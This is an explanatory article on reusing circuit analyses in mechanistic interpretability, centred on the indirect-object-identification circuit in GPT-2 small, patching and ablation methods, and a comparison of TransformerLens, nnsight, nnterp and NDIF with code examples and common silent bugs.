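# Shared tools and reusable circuit analyses in mechanistic interpretability

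## What a circuit analysis is and what others can reuse from it

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine learning that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Some results concern a single part, such as a unit in an image model that responds to one visual concept. Others concern a circuit, which is a subset of a model's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers claim performs a particular task. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), research on circuits focuses on how those components interact.

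A circuit analysis normally covers one model and one narrow task. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the search for circuits as labor-intensive, which is a good reason to start from someone else's finished analysis. The usual starting point is a study of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how this model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Linguists call Mary the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call the IOI circuit the most studied language-model circuit.

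### Components and the residual stream

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a block of ordinary neurons. Researchers usually treat the 144 heads and 12 MLPs as the model's components.

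These parts communicate through the residual stream, a vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. A component "reads" from the stream by applying a linear map to it, and "writes" by adding its output back in. Every later component can therefore read what an earlier one adds, and researchers call each such connection an edge. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, which determine the probability of each possible next token.

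Attention heads move information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key from every position up to that point. The closer the match, the larger the weight that position gets, and a head is said to "attend" to positions with large weights. The head then adds up the value vectors from all those positions, in proportion to the weights, and writes the result. Queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what the head copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two parts are separable, so a researcher can study either one alone. MLPs process each position separately, and IOI requires carrying a name from early in the sentence to its end, so Wang and colleagues concentrated on heads.

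The prompts come from 15 sentence templates, filled in with first names from a list of 100 and with everyday places and objects. Every filler is one token long, so that positions line up across sentences. The main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer, here Mary's minus John's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. A difference of 3.56 means that Mary is about 35 times as probable as John. The right name had a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3% of the prompts, though its average probability was only 49%.

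*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes practical advantages of the logit difference. A component that raises both names' logits equally cancels out in the subtraction, so the result leaves out components that only predict that a name comes next. The logit difference is also close to linear in the residual stream, so each component's contribution is roughly an amount added or subtracted. One weakness is that a change that simply damages the model can lower John's logit more than Mary's and so look like an improvement.

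### Patching, ablation and faithfulness

To find out which components produce a logit difference, researchers change internal values and watch the output. They begin with a matched pair of prompts: a clean prompt, such as the sentence about Mary and John, and a corrupted prompt that differs only in the detail that decides the answer. "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" will do, since the right answer is now John. Activation patching then takes three runs, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay them out:

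1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the outputs of its components.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logits.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with its stored clean value.

If the third run swings back towards Mary, the component carries information that separates the two prompts. To put a number on the swing, Zhang and Nanda scale it so that 0 means no better than the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery:

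effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference, always Mary's logit minus John's. If the clean run gives 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run −2.1, the effect is 1.4 / 7, or 0.2.

Patching can also put corrupted values into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising and the version above denoising, and warn that the two are not symmetric. Denoising shows that a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising shows that it is necessary. For example, corrupting one component changes nothing if another can do the same job alone, while restoring one component changes nothing if the job also needs another that is still corrupted.

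The choice of corrupted prompt also matters, because patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping which name is repeated picks out components that track who the repeated person is. Using a third name instead, so that no name repeats, picks out components that detect repetition. Both tests would miss a component that promotes names in general, since a name comes next in every version.

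A full patching sweep needs a separate run for each component. Attribution patching, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes, instead estimates the results from gradients with two forward passes and one backward pass.

Ablation removes a component's contribution altogether. The crudest way is to set its output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the usual average. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used the mean instead. They averaged over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". An average over IOI prompts would have preserved whatever those prompts share, including the information that one name occurs twice, which is half of the task. Another option is to substitute the value from one specific other prompt, which is the same operation as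 noising.

With ablation a researcher can score a whole circuit: ablate everything outside it, and see how much of the behaviour is left. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit then reproduces the full model's output. For IOI the usual score is the percentage of logit difference recovered. Miller and colleagues write it as

100 × (F_correct − F_incorrect) / (M_correct − M_incorrect)

where M is the full model, F is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and the subscripts pick out the logits of the right and wrong names. Say the full model gives Mary 16 and John 12, a difference of 4. With only the circuit intact, Mary gets 14.5 and John 11.5, a difference of 3. The circuit recovers 75%. Both logits fell, but only the gap counts. A score below zero means that John now beats Mary, and a score above 100% means that the ablation took out parts that were working against the right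 answer. The result also depends on the kind of ablation, so a percentage without its method means little.

### Path patching

Ordinary patching changes a component's output for everything downstream. If patching head A alters the answer, A may have acted on the logits directly, or it may have acted on head B, which did the rest. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to tell these cases apart. It changes what one component (the sender) passes to another (the receiver) and leaves the sender's other routes alone. For two prompts, an original and a new one, the procedure takes four runs:

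1. Run the model on the new prompt and store all values.
2. Run the model on the original prompt and store all values.
3. Run the original prompt with every head frozen at its stored original value, except the sender, which gets its value from the new prompt. Save what the receiver would now compute.
4. Run the original prompt once more, overwrite the receiver with the saved value, and let everything after it recompute as normal.

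The change in logit difference in the last run measures how important the route from sender to receiver is. Freezing the heads blocks every indirect route through another head. MLPs are still recomputed in the third run, so a path this paper calls "direct" may pass through MLPs.

Zhang and Nanda tried to recover the IOI circuit with plain activation patching, one head at a time. They counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Using logit difference as the measure, they found only one of the three heads that write the answer. They concluded that finding the full circuit had required both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

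In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the method from single paths to any set of paths through a model. They rewrite the network so that each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. For example, a two-layer network with skip connections computes f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x. Each of the four occurrences of x is the start of a path and can be given a different prompt. To test a claim about which paths matter, a researcher feeds the original prompt to those paths and another prompt to the rest, then measures the change in output, which should be zero if the claim is right.

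### How the IOI circuit works

Wang and colleagues give a three-step procedure for the task: find all the names so far, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. They claim that a circuit of 26 attention heads implements it. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

| Class | Heads | Where it acts | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after the first "John" | note that "John" came just before |
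| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | find the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | find the same place through the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the last token | turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the last token | copy the name they attend to into the output |
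| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | the last token | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | the last token | copy the name when the name movers are out of action |

The classes add up to 26 heads, but the abstract on the ICLR conference page for *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer. Using path patching from each head to the logits, they found three heads whose loss sharply lowered the logit difference. At the last token, these heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. To test whether the heads copy names in general, they passed name vectors directly through each head's value and output matrices and looked at the highest-ranked tokens. The input name was in the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an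 average head. Path patching also identified heads 10.7 and 11.10, which push the model away from the correct answer.

Wang and colleagues then worked backwards to ask why the name movers attend more to Mary than to John. Four heads affect the name movers' queries, and patching all four shifts attention back towards the first "John". Wang and colleagues named them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject. They separated two kinds of information in these heads' output, which name to avoid and which position to avoid, and could reverse either one by patching in values from altered sentences. The normal logit difference on these prompts was 3.55. It fell to 1.77 with the name reversed, −0.99 with the position reversed, and −3.16 with both reversed. Position therefore carries more weight than the name, by roughly 2.3 to 1 in the simple additive formula that Wang and colleagues fitted.

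The position comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching the S-inhibition heads reduced the logit difference. Altering the position information in the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads had at least 88% of that effect, while changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8%. There is less evidence for these early heads than for the name movers, and Wang and colleagues list checks of the early heads' weights that they didn't have time to do.

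When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads took over. The researchers classed eight of these as backup name movers, choosing heads with an effect above 2% that did not already belong to another class. They call this choice arbitrary but say the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour. The total of 26 heads in the circuit therefore depends partly on a cut-off.

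### Three tests of the circuit

The most quoted figure comes from the faithfulness test. The full model averages 3.56 and the circuit falls 0.46 short, at 3.10, or 87% of the full model. The paper's appendix implies a lower figure, which matters for anyone trying to reproduce the result. Its table on individual heads lists the intact circuit at 2.62, or 74%, perhaps from a different run. In the same table, removing the two negative heads raises the circuit to 4.07, or 114% of the full model.

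Faithfulness is a weak test by itself. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit.

The completeness test removes the same set of heads from the circuit and the full model, then compares their logit differences. If the circuit is complete, these should stay close whichever heads are removed. If a model has two redundant mechanisms and the circuit includes only one, removing that one greatly weakens the circuit but barely affects the model. There are far too many sets of heads to try them all. With random sets, and with whole classes removed at a time, the 26-head circuit tracked the model well and the simple circuit did not. A greedy search for the sets that produced the largest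 gaps then found gaps of up to 3.09 for the larger circuit. This is 87% of the full model's original logit difference of 3.56, and here a higher percentage is worse. The simple circuit did about as badly under this search, and the sets it found mixed heads from several classes in ways that Wang and colleagues could not interpret.

Minimality requires every head in the circuit to affect the logit difference once some set of other heads has been removed. All 26 heads pass, each with an effect of at least 1% of the full logit difference, but some only narrowly. For example, with the name movers and negative heads already removed, removing backup head 9.0 lowers the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41.

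Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running in all of these tests, so the 26 heads have been shown to do the task only with the MLPs intact. Ablating the first MLP alone reverses the sign of the logit difference, and ablating all the later ones together takes it to −1.1.

### What can be reused

A study like this leaves five things that others can pick up:

- the code, which Redwood Research published in a repository called Easy-Transformer;
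- the prompts, meaning the templates, the word lists and the three-name sentences for ablation;
- the list of components, 26 heads and the token positions where they act;
- the roles, such as "name mover" or "S-inhibition head";
- the algorithm, in this case the three steps from names to answer.

The parts of a circuit analysis differ in how much they assume about the model. Reusing the code requires only that it computes what it should, not that any claim about GPT-2 is true. The algorithm is a claim about how the whole computation works, and it depends on the roles assigned to the components, which in turn depend on the list of components. An error in the list therefore undermines the roles, but the list can still be right when a role is wrong. A researcher can reuse the parts a project needs without taking a position on the rest.

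Many studies need only the prompts from a circuit analysis. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of where GPT-2 small goes wrong, chose IOI because the answer is one token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and the results can be compared with earlier circuit findings. It measured an accuracy of 79.7%, well below the 99.3% of Wang and colleagues. The two figures need not conflict, because the same task can be scored in different ways. The 99.3% counts prompts where the model ranks Mary above John, and a score that required Mary to rank above every other token would be lower.

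The component list is a claim about which parts of the network matter for a behavior. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that localization "does not consider what computations" those parts perform. Other researchers can use the list as a reference circuit, a published answer to compare new results with, without taking a view on why those heads matter. The list holds only for the prompts and the ablation used to produce it.

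Roles are easier to get wrong, and they can change in retelling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes GPT-5 as saying that the S-inhibition heads suppress John's logit at the final position. In the original study, they change where the name movers attend. New evidence can also change a role. Wang and colleagues had guessed that the negative name movers hedge against confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) then studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text and found a more general role. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", it lowers the score of a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. An ablation that kept only this behaviour preserved 76.9% of the head's effect. Head 10.7 is still in the IOI circuit, but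 "negative name mover" now describes only one case of what it does.

Later work also revised the explanation of the backup heads. Wang and colleagues suspected that the redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same kind of compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. Backup heads account for only part of the compensation. When the three name movers are ablated, McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of it to the two negative heads, which have less to suppress once the name movers no longer promote Mary. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds that the model's final normalisation step also contributes, because ablation changes the size of the residual stream and this step rescales what is left.

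The proposed algorithm is the part of a circuit analysis that requires the most care to reuse. A simple explanation can include the right components and still miss much of what they do, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found with induction heads in a two-layer model. The textbook account, in which a previous-token head feeds an induction head and nothing else matters, explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding paths through other first-layer heads raised that to 48.6%, and the account still needed further changes.

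Wang and colleagues give a similar warning about their IOI analysis. They used the three-step algorithm to predict that the model would fail if they added a sentence repeating the other name. They inserted "Mary had a good day" between an opening in which John and Mary go to the store and an ending in which John hands over some milk. GPT-2 small then preferred John 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, so the prediction was right in direction. But both names now occur twice, so the algorithm, followed exactly, would remove both and have no name left to output, while the model still preferred Mary in about 77% of cases.

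## Choosing a library and checking that it runs the original model

Reusing a circuit analysis requires software that can read and change a model's internal values while the model runs. Most language models with downloadable weights are available through Transformers, a Python library from Hugging Face. It contains separate code for each architecture and builds on PyTorch, a general framework for neural networks. PyTorch can attach a function to any module of a network to read or alter the module's input or output. Interpretability libraries use this mechanism to name useful places in the network, called hooks, and add tools for storing and patching values there.

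These libraries differ mainly in whose code computes the model's output. Some rewrite every architecture in one common form, while others wrap the Hugging Face code and run it.

### Rewriting the model or wrapping it

Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens reimplemented models in the library's own code. Neel Nanda created the library after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. In its README, he recalls being frustrated that open-source tools helped people use or train models but did little to help them look inside. The main class, HookedTransformer, is a single transformer implementation that can load the published weights of many models. A researcher can write an analysis once and run it on any of them, because activations such as the layer 0 attention pattern have the same name and layout in every model.

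The drawback is the work of adding models, which *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) calls the biggest pain point of the old versions. Someone had to reimplement each new architecture, and any difference from the Hugging Face version could be a bug. By version 2.0, the library covered about two dozen model families.

Some differences from the original models did reach users. The maintainers urged everyone to install version 2.2.0, which greatly improved accuracy across models, according to the release notes reproduced by Safety CLI. Version 2.9.0 also brought several models closer to their behaviour in Transformers, according to TransformerLens' *Releases*. The two versions date from July and November 2024, according to piwheels' *transformer-lens*, a package index page. An analysis that predates these releases may describe a model slightly different from the published one, so any account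 of a result should include the library version.

Wrapping avoids most of this work. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents nnsight, which runs on arbitrary PyTorch networks and exposes every module's inputs and outputs. The paper also describes pyvene, a higher-level wrapper. The user configures an intervention, and pyvene attaches the hooks that collect or overwrite the values.

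The drawback of a wrapper is that it inherits whatever Hugging Face does. The most common problem is that module names differ between models. GPT-2's layers are in `model.transformer.h` and Llama's are in `model.model.layers`, so code for one fails on the other. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) is a thin layer over nnsight that standardizes these names. The output of layer 5 becomes `model.layers_output[5]` in GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and other families, while the Hugging Face code still does the computing.

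TransformerLens changed its approach in version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026. Its new class, TransformerBridge, keeps the Hugging Face model and adds an adapter for each architecture. The adapter records which Hugging Face module serves as the embedding, attention, MLP or normalisation, and puts the same hooks on each. The caching and patching functions work as before.

The Hugging Face code doesn't expose every intermediate value in attention, so TransformerBridge still reconstructs the calculation for some architectures, which can introduce errors. The project's repository, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, documents one in the adapter for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5. Like many models, ERNIE encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its queries and keys. ERNIE pairs neighbouring numbers, but the bridge paired them as Llama does, which made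 the logits wrong by up to 13.6. By comparison, the whole effect in the IOI study was a logit difference of 3.56. The contributors fixed the pairing and then confirmed that the adapter agreed with the original model.

Speed gives little reason to prefer one library. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed nnsight, pyvene, TransformerLens and a smaller toolkit called baukit on a batch of 32 IOI prompts. TransformerLens took roughly three to four and a half times as long as the others to load a model, probably because it was converting the weights. On Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the four libraries patched activations at nearly the same speed. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that patching times are comparable on all three models they tried, but their figures show TransformerLens taking almost three times as long on GPT2-XL. All the timings predate TransformerBridge.

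### Deferred tracing in nnsight and remote runs on NDIF

With nnsight, a researcher writes an intervention as ordinary PyTorch code inside a Python `with` block. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, nnsight first records the operations without running them, as an intervention graph that shows which values feed into which operations. When the block ends, nnsight joins this graph to the model's own computation and runs the two together. Links called getters carry values from the model into the researcher's operations, and links called setters carry the results back.

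The joined graph may not contain a loop, so an intervention can't use the output of layer 10 to change layer 5 in the same run, since layer 10 depends on layer 5. Instead, the researcher can store the value in one run and insert it in another. Because execution is deferred, an intermediate value isn't available to the rest of the program unless the researcher calls `.save()` on it, and the usual habit of printing values line by line doesn't work. But nnsight can check the shapes and data types of tensors before anything runs.

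A researcher can also save an intervention graph as a file, put it under version control, or send it to another computer that has the model in memory. Adding `remote=True` to the trace sends the graph to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that runs it on a preloaded model and returns only the saved values. If the graph computes a logit difference on the server, only that number needs to be sent back. Several people can share one copy of the model because their interventions don't change its weights.

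Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NDIF because interpretability research lagged behind the models available. In their survey of 184 papers, 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They compared NDIF with their own computing cluster on models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Running an experiment remotely added a roughly constant delay, but patching was faster on NDIF for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. NDIF also saves loading time, which grows almost linearly with model size on a researcher's own hardware. Researchers can use only models that NDIF hosts and that the provider has authorised them to download, so they can't use it to study the internals of closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude.

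### One activation patch in two libraries

This example uses GPT-2 small and the two prompts about Mary and John. It copies the residual stream entering layer 9 at the last token of the clean prompt into the corrupted run. By then the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 have written their output, but the name movers in layers 9 and 10 have not yet read it. If Wang and colleagues' account is right, the answer should shift back towards Mary.

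In TransformerLens 3:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

clean = "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
corrupted = "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
clean_ids = bridge.to_tokens(clean, prepend_bos=False)
corrupted_ids = bridge.to_tokens(corrupted, prepend_bos=False)

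_, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(clean_ids)
stored = cache["blocks.9.hook_in"]

def patch(value, hook):
    value[:, -1] = stored[:, -1]
    return value

logits = bridge.run_with_hooks(
    corrupted_ids, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.9.hook_in", patch)])
```

In nnsight, with the same two prompts:

```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel

lm = LanguageModel("openai-community/gpt2")

with lm.trace(clean):
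    stored = lm.transformer.h[9].input.save()

with lm.trace(corrupted):
    lm.transformer.h[9].input[:, -1] = stored[:, -1]
    out = lm.output.save()

logits = out["logits"]
```

TransformerLens passes the hooked value to a function, which returns the altered version. In nnsight the patch is an assignment, but the code refers to the layer by its Hugging Face name, which is different for Llama. Both snippets leave out the unpatched corrupted run, which the effect formula also requires.

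### How many models each library covers

According to Larson, TransformerLens 3.0 supported 48 architectures and 9,000 models at its release. A package listing, depscope's *transformer-lens*, shows a version 3.1.0. By early September 2026, the repository had dozens more adapters, including ones for Llama 4, Gemma 4, GLM-4.7-Flash and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL. It could also load models across several GPUs, which version 3.0 could not. Many of the new adapters list Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, as co-author. Larson had announced plans for a tool in which Claude drafts adapters.

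A model listed as "supported" may not have been tested at full size. Contributors test an adapter by comparing its output with the Hugging Face model's, but the full model is often too big for their machines. For GLM-4.7-Flash and Llama 4, they tested tiny versions of the architecture with random weights and left the real models on a list to verify on bigger hardware. A test on a tiny model can show that the arithmetic matches, but it can't detect faults in the published weights, the tokenizer or the loading of a very large model. The function `list_supported_models` has a `verified_only` option, and TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models* gives a status and a verification date for each model. Support for Mamba, a type of network without attention heads, is still preliminary.

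Dumas lists 26 model classes that work with nnterp, though access to attention weights was still unfinished for four of them, including the class for OpenAI's gpt-oss models. This list is a better guide than the nnterp paper's count of architecture families, which is 16 in one place and 21 in another. nnsight works with any PyTorch network, but without a guarantee that the values are where a researcher expects them.

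### What the old weight processing changed

By default, TransformerLens 1 and 2 altered a model's weights when loading it, to make them easier to interpret. The alterations don't affect the model's predictions, but they change many of its internal values. The new class, TransformerBridge, makes these alterations only if the user asks, so an old notebook can run on it without errors but give different results.

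Most of the changes concern layer normalisation. Before an attention layer or MLP reads the residual stream, GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a learned scale *w* and adds a learned bias *b*. For a residual-stream vector *x*:

x̂ = (x − mean(x)) / √(variance(x) + ε)

LN(x) = x̂ ⊙ w + b

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The next step is always linear, with some weight matrix *W* and bias *B*:

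y = LN(x) W + B = (x̂ ⊙ w + b) W + B = x̂ (diag(w) W) + (bW + B)

The scale and the bias can therefore move into the next layer. The library replaces *W* with diag(w)W and *B* with bW + B. This step, called folding the layer norm, gives the same *y*. The division stays because it is not linear, since doubling *x* leaves x̂ the same. A notes file in the repository, *further comments*, suggests treating the divisor as a constant in most analyses, and taking more care when a circuit supplies a large share of the residual stream. The divisor matters in ablation, for example, because the final normalisation contributes to self-repair.

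The library can centre the writing weights because every later layer subtracts the mean of the residual stream before reading it. Suppose a component adds (5, 1, 3) to a three-entry stream. The mean of these entries is 3, so adding (2, −2, 0) would have the same effect. The library makes this change once, in the weights of every component that writes to the stream. It also centres the weights that read from the stream. The entries of x̂ add up to zero, so subtracting the same number from every entry in a column of diag(w)W doesn't change *y*.

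Centring the unembedding subtracts the average logit over the whole vocabulary from every logit. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, gives the same result if every logit falls by the same amount. In the example with 16 for Mary and 12 for John, an average logit of 5 would make the centred logits 11 and 7, and the difference would still be 4. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, centring is meant to keep researchers from being misled by components that raise every logit equally.

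There is also a fourth step, which moves the attention heads' value biases. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so a constant bias on the values always adds the same vector to its output. TransformerLens takes this vector out of each head and adds it to the bias of the attention layer:

new b_O = b_O + Σ b_V W_O (summed over heads)

Larson's announcement lists only the other three steps as former defaults, but the compatibility mode that restores the old behaviour does all four.

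| Quantity | Effect of the old processing on GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| Probabilities and log probabilities | none |
| Logit differences | none |
| Attention patterns | none |
| A single logit | shifts by an amount common to the whole vocabulary |
| Residual stream and component outputs | lose their mean |
| Normalised input to a layer | lacks the learned scale and bias |
| One head's output | loses a constant vector |
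| Weight matrices | change, so calculations directly on them do too |

Activation patching with the logit difference gives the same result on raw and processed weights, apart from rounding. Mean ablation does too, because any constant vector in a head's output is also in its average. Zero ablation of a single head can give different scores on the two versions. On raw weights, it removes the head's share of the value bias. Processing moves that share into the layer's bias, where zero ablation of the head doesn't remove it.

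Direct logit attribution is at greater risk. This method multiplies a component's output by the unembedding to estimate how much the component adds to each logit by itself. The final layer norm comes in between, and with processed weights its learned scale is already part of the unembedding. A notebook that relies on this will leave the scale out if someone moves it to TransformerBridge, and nothing will look wrong. One line after loading restores the old behaviour:

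```python
bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()
```

The TransformerLens migration guide recommends this call for any code that depends on processed weights. HookedTransformer still exists in version 3 and processes weights by default, but the maintainers intend to remove it in the next major version.

Llama and many other recent models use a variant called RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. The mean of the residual stream therefore affects the output, so the justification for centring the reading and writing weights no longer holds. Users can still fold the learned scale into the next layer, but RMSNorm has no bias to fold. According to the TransformerLens documentation, users should switch off both bias folding and centring when they fold RMSNorm.

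A rewritten model can also lose settings that came with the original. A commenter on the post *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* gives code for loading the modified GPT-2 into HookedTransformer. The code has to reset LayerNorm's ε by hand in every block because TransformerLens overwrites it. Without that step, the model would again apply the normalisation it was fine-tuned to work without.

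### Comparing the output with the original

A short test can catch many of these problems. It loads the same model directly from Hugging Face, gives both versions the same tokens and compares log probabilities, which weight processing should not alter:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM

original = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "openai-community/gpt2", attn_implementation="eager").eval()

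with torch.no_grad():
    a = original(clean_ids).logits.log_softmax(-1)
    b = bridge(clean_ids).log_softmax(-1)

print((a - b).abs().max())
```

For GPT-2 small in 32-bit precision, the largest gap should be close to zero. The test uses "eager" attention, the plain version in Transformers, so that both models do the same arithmetic. Faster versions never store the attention pattern, so hooks can't read it. The TransformerBridge adapters use the eager version for this reason, and nnterp switches to it when a user sets `enable_attention_probs=True`.

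Only some models expect a special start-of-text token before the text. For GPT-2, TransformerLens adds one by default, while the Hugging Face tokenizer that nnsight uses does not, so the patching example turns it off. The extra token also moves every later token up by one position, so a circuit defined at position 10 without the token is at position 11 with it.

The right default depends on the model. TransformerLens 2.9.0 turned the token off for the Bloom family. The Qwen models have no start token, so the bridge fell back to inserting an end-of-turn token in its place. Qwen2.5-VL 3B then generated nothing, as if the conversation were over, until the contributors changed the default. The test above can miss a fault like this because it gives both models the same tokens, so printing the tokens as well is useful.

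**Numerical precision.** Large models usually run in 16-bit formats to save memory. One of these, bfloat16, has only eight significant binary digits, so the numbers it can represent between 8 and 16 are 1/16 (about 0.06) apart. Backup head 9.0 was kept in the IOI circuit because of a drop of 0.04, which is smaller than that gap. Averaging over many prompts helps, but small effects need to be measured in 32-bit precision or checked against a 32-bit run.

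Even the original code can give different outputs for the same input. The repository describes a case in which the Hugging Face code ran a tiny, randomly initialised version of IBM's Bamba. Storing values from earlier tokens instead of recomputing them shifted the attention output by up to 0.019. At one point the top two candidates for the next token were only 0.0027 apart, and the model's choice flipped. A different word in generated text is therefore weak evidence of a faulty wrapper. Comparing the log probabilities shows how large the difference is.

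TransformerBridge uses the hook names `hook_in` and `hook_out` throughout. For example, the hook for the residual stream entering layer 0, formerly `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, is now `blocks.0.hook_in`. The old names still work in version 3, but Larson says version 4 might remove them.

TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* gives `attn.hook_out` as the new name for two old hooks, the attention layer's output and the residual stream after attention. The residual stream after attention is the sum of the block's input and the attention output, so one name can't refer to both. The page also lists the normalised vector and the number that normalises it under one new name. These mistakes may be in the documentation and not in the software. A user can check the attention hooks by caching the block's input and both old hooks and testing whether the sum holds.

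### Changes that break code silently

A wrapper can stop giving correct results when the library it wraps changes, even if its own code stays the same. In version 4.54 of Transformers, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began to return a tensor (an array of numbers) instead of a tuple (a Python container) with the tensor as its first item. Dumas reports that this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

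To see why there was no error message, take a line that sets a layer's output at the last token to zero:

```python
layer.output[0][:, -1] = 0
```

When `output` is a tuple, `output[0]` is the whole tensor, with dimensions for prompt, token position and vector entry. `[:, -1]` then selects the last token, and the line wipes that token's entire vector. When `output` is a tensor, `output[0]` selects the first prompt, which leaves only token position and vector entry. `[:, -1]` then selects the last entry at every position, so the line wipes only one of the thousands of numbers in each token's vector. The program runs without raising an error and the ablation seems to have almost no effect, so a researcher could easily conclude that the layer doesn't matter.

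nnterp's `layers_output` always gives the tensor, whichever form Hugging Face returns. The library also runs tests whenever it loads a model. They check that:

- the outputs of the modules have the expected shapes;
- the attention weights add up to 1, if the user has enabled them;
- interventions change the model's output;
- skipping layers preserves causality.

Dumas writes that the tests caught the 4.54 change on the day it came out. He also calls them sanity checks that don't guarantee correctness, and subtle bugs in the attention hooks could go undetected. None of the listed tests would detect an unwanted start token or a loss of precision. Users can run the full set on a custom model with `python -m nnterp run_tests`.

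TransformerBridge also had a silent fault. Dropout should be active only during training, but the bridge's wrappers stayed in training mode. As a result, in models with a non-zero dropout setting, the reconstructed attention dropped values at random during ordinary use. The problem became apparent when contributors added ByteDance's Seed-OSS, whose small test model has dropout set to 0.1. Running the same prompt twice and comparing the logits exposes this kind of fault in seconds.

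Patching code also needs a test with a known answer. One such test patches the residual stream after the final block, at the last token. The logits for the next token depend on nothing else, so replacing the corrupted value with the clean one must give an effect of 1, apart from rounding. With the tuple mistake, the patch would replace only one entry of the vector, and the effect would be well below 1. Since an update can break working code, it makes sense to record the exact versions of PyTorch, Transformers and the interpretability library, and to repeat these tests after changing any of them.

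### Which library for which project

For models below about 3 billion parameters, running locally is usually simpler and, according to the NDIF timings, faster. For larger models, the choice depends on the available hardware and whether NDIF hosts the model.

| Project | First choice | Check before starting |
|---|---|---|
| Old TransformerLens notebook on GPT-2 | TransformerBridge in compatibility mode | results against the library version that the notebook used |
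| Individual attention heads in a model that fits on local hardware | TransformerBridge | whether the maintainers have verified this exact model |
| The same layer-level intervention in several model families | nnterp | whether attention weights are available for each family |
| A custom network, or an experiment that changes gradients or training | nnsight | names and shapes of the modules |
| A model too large for local hardware | nnsight with NDIF | whether NDIF hosts the model |
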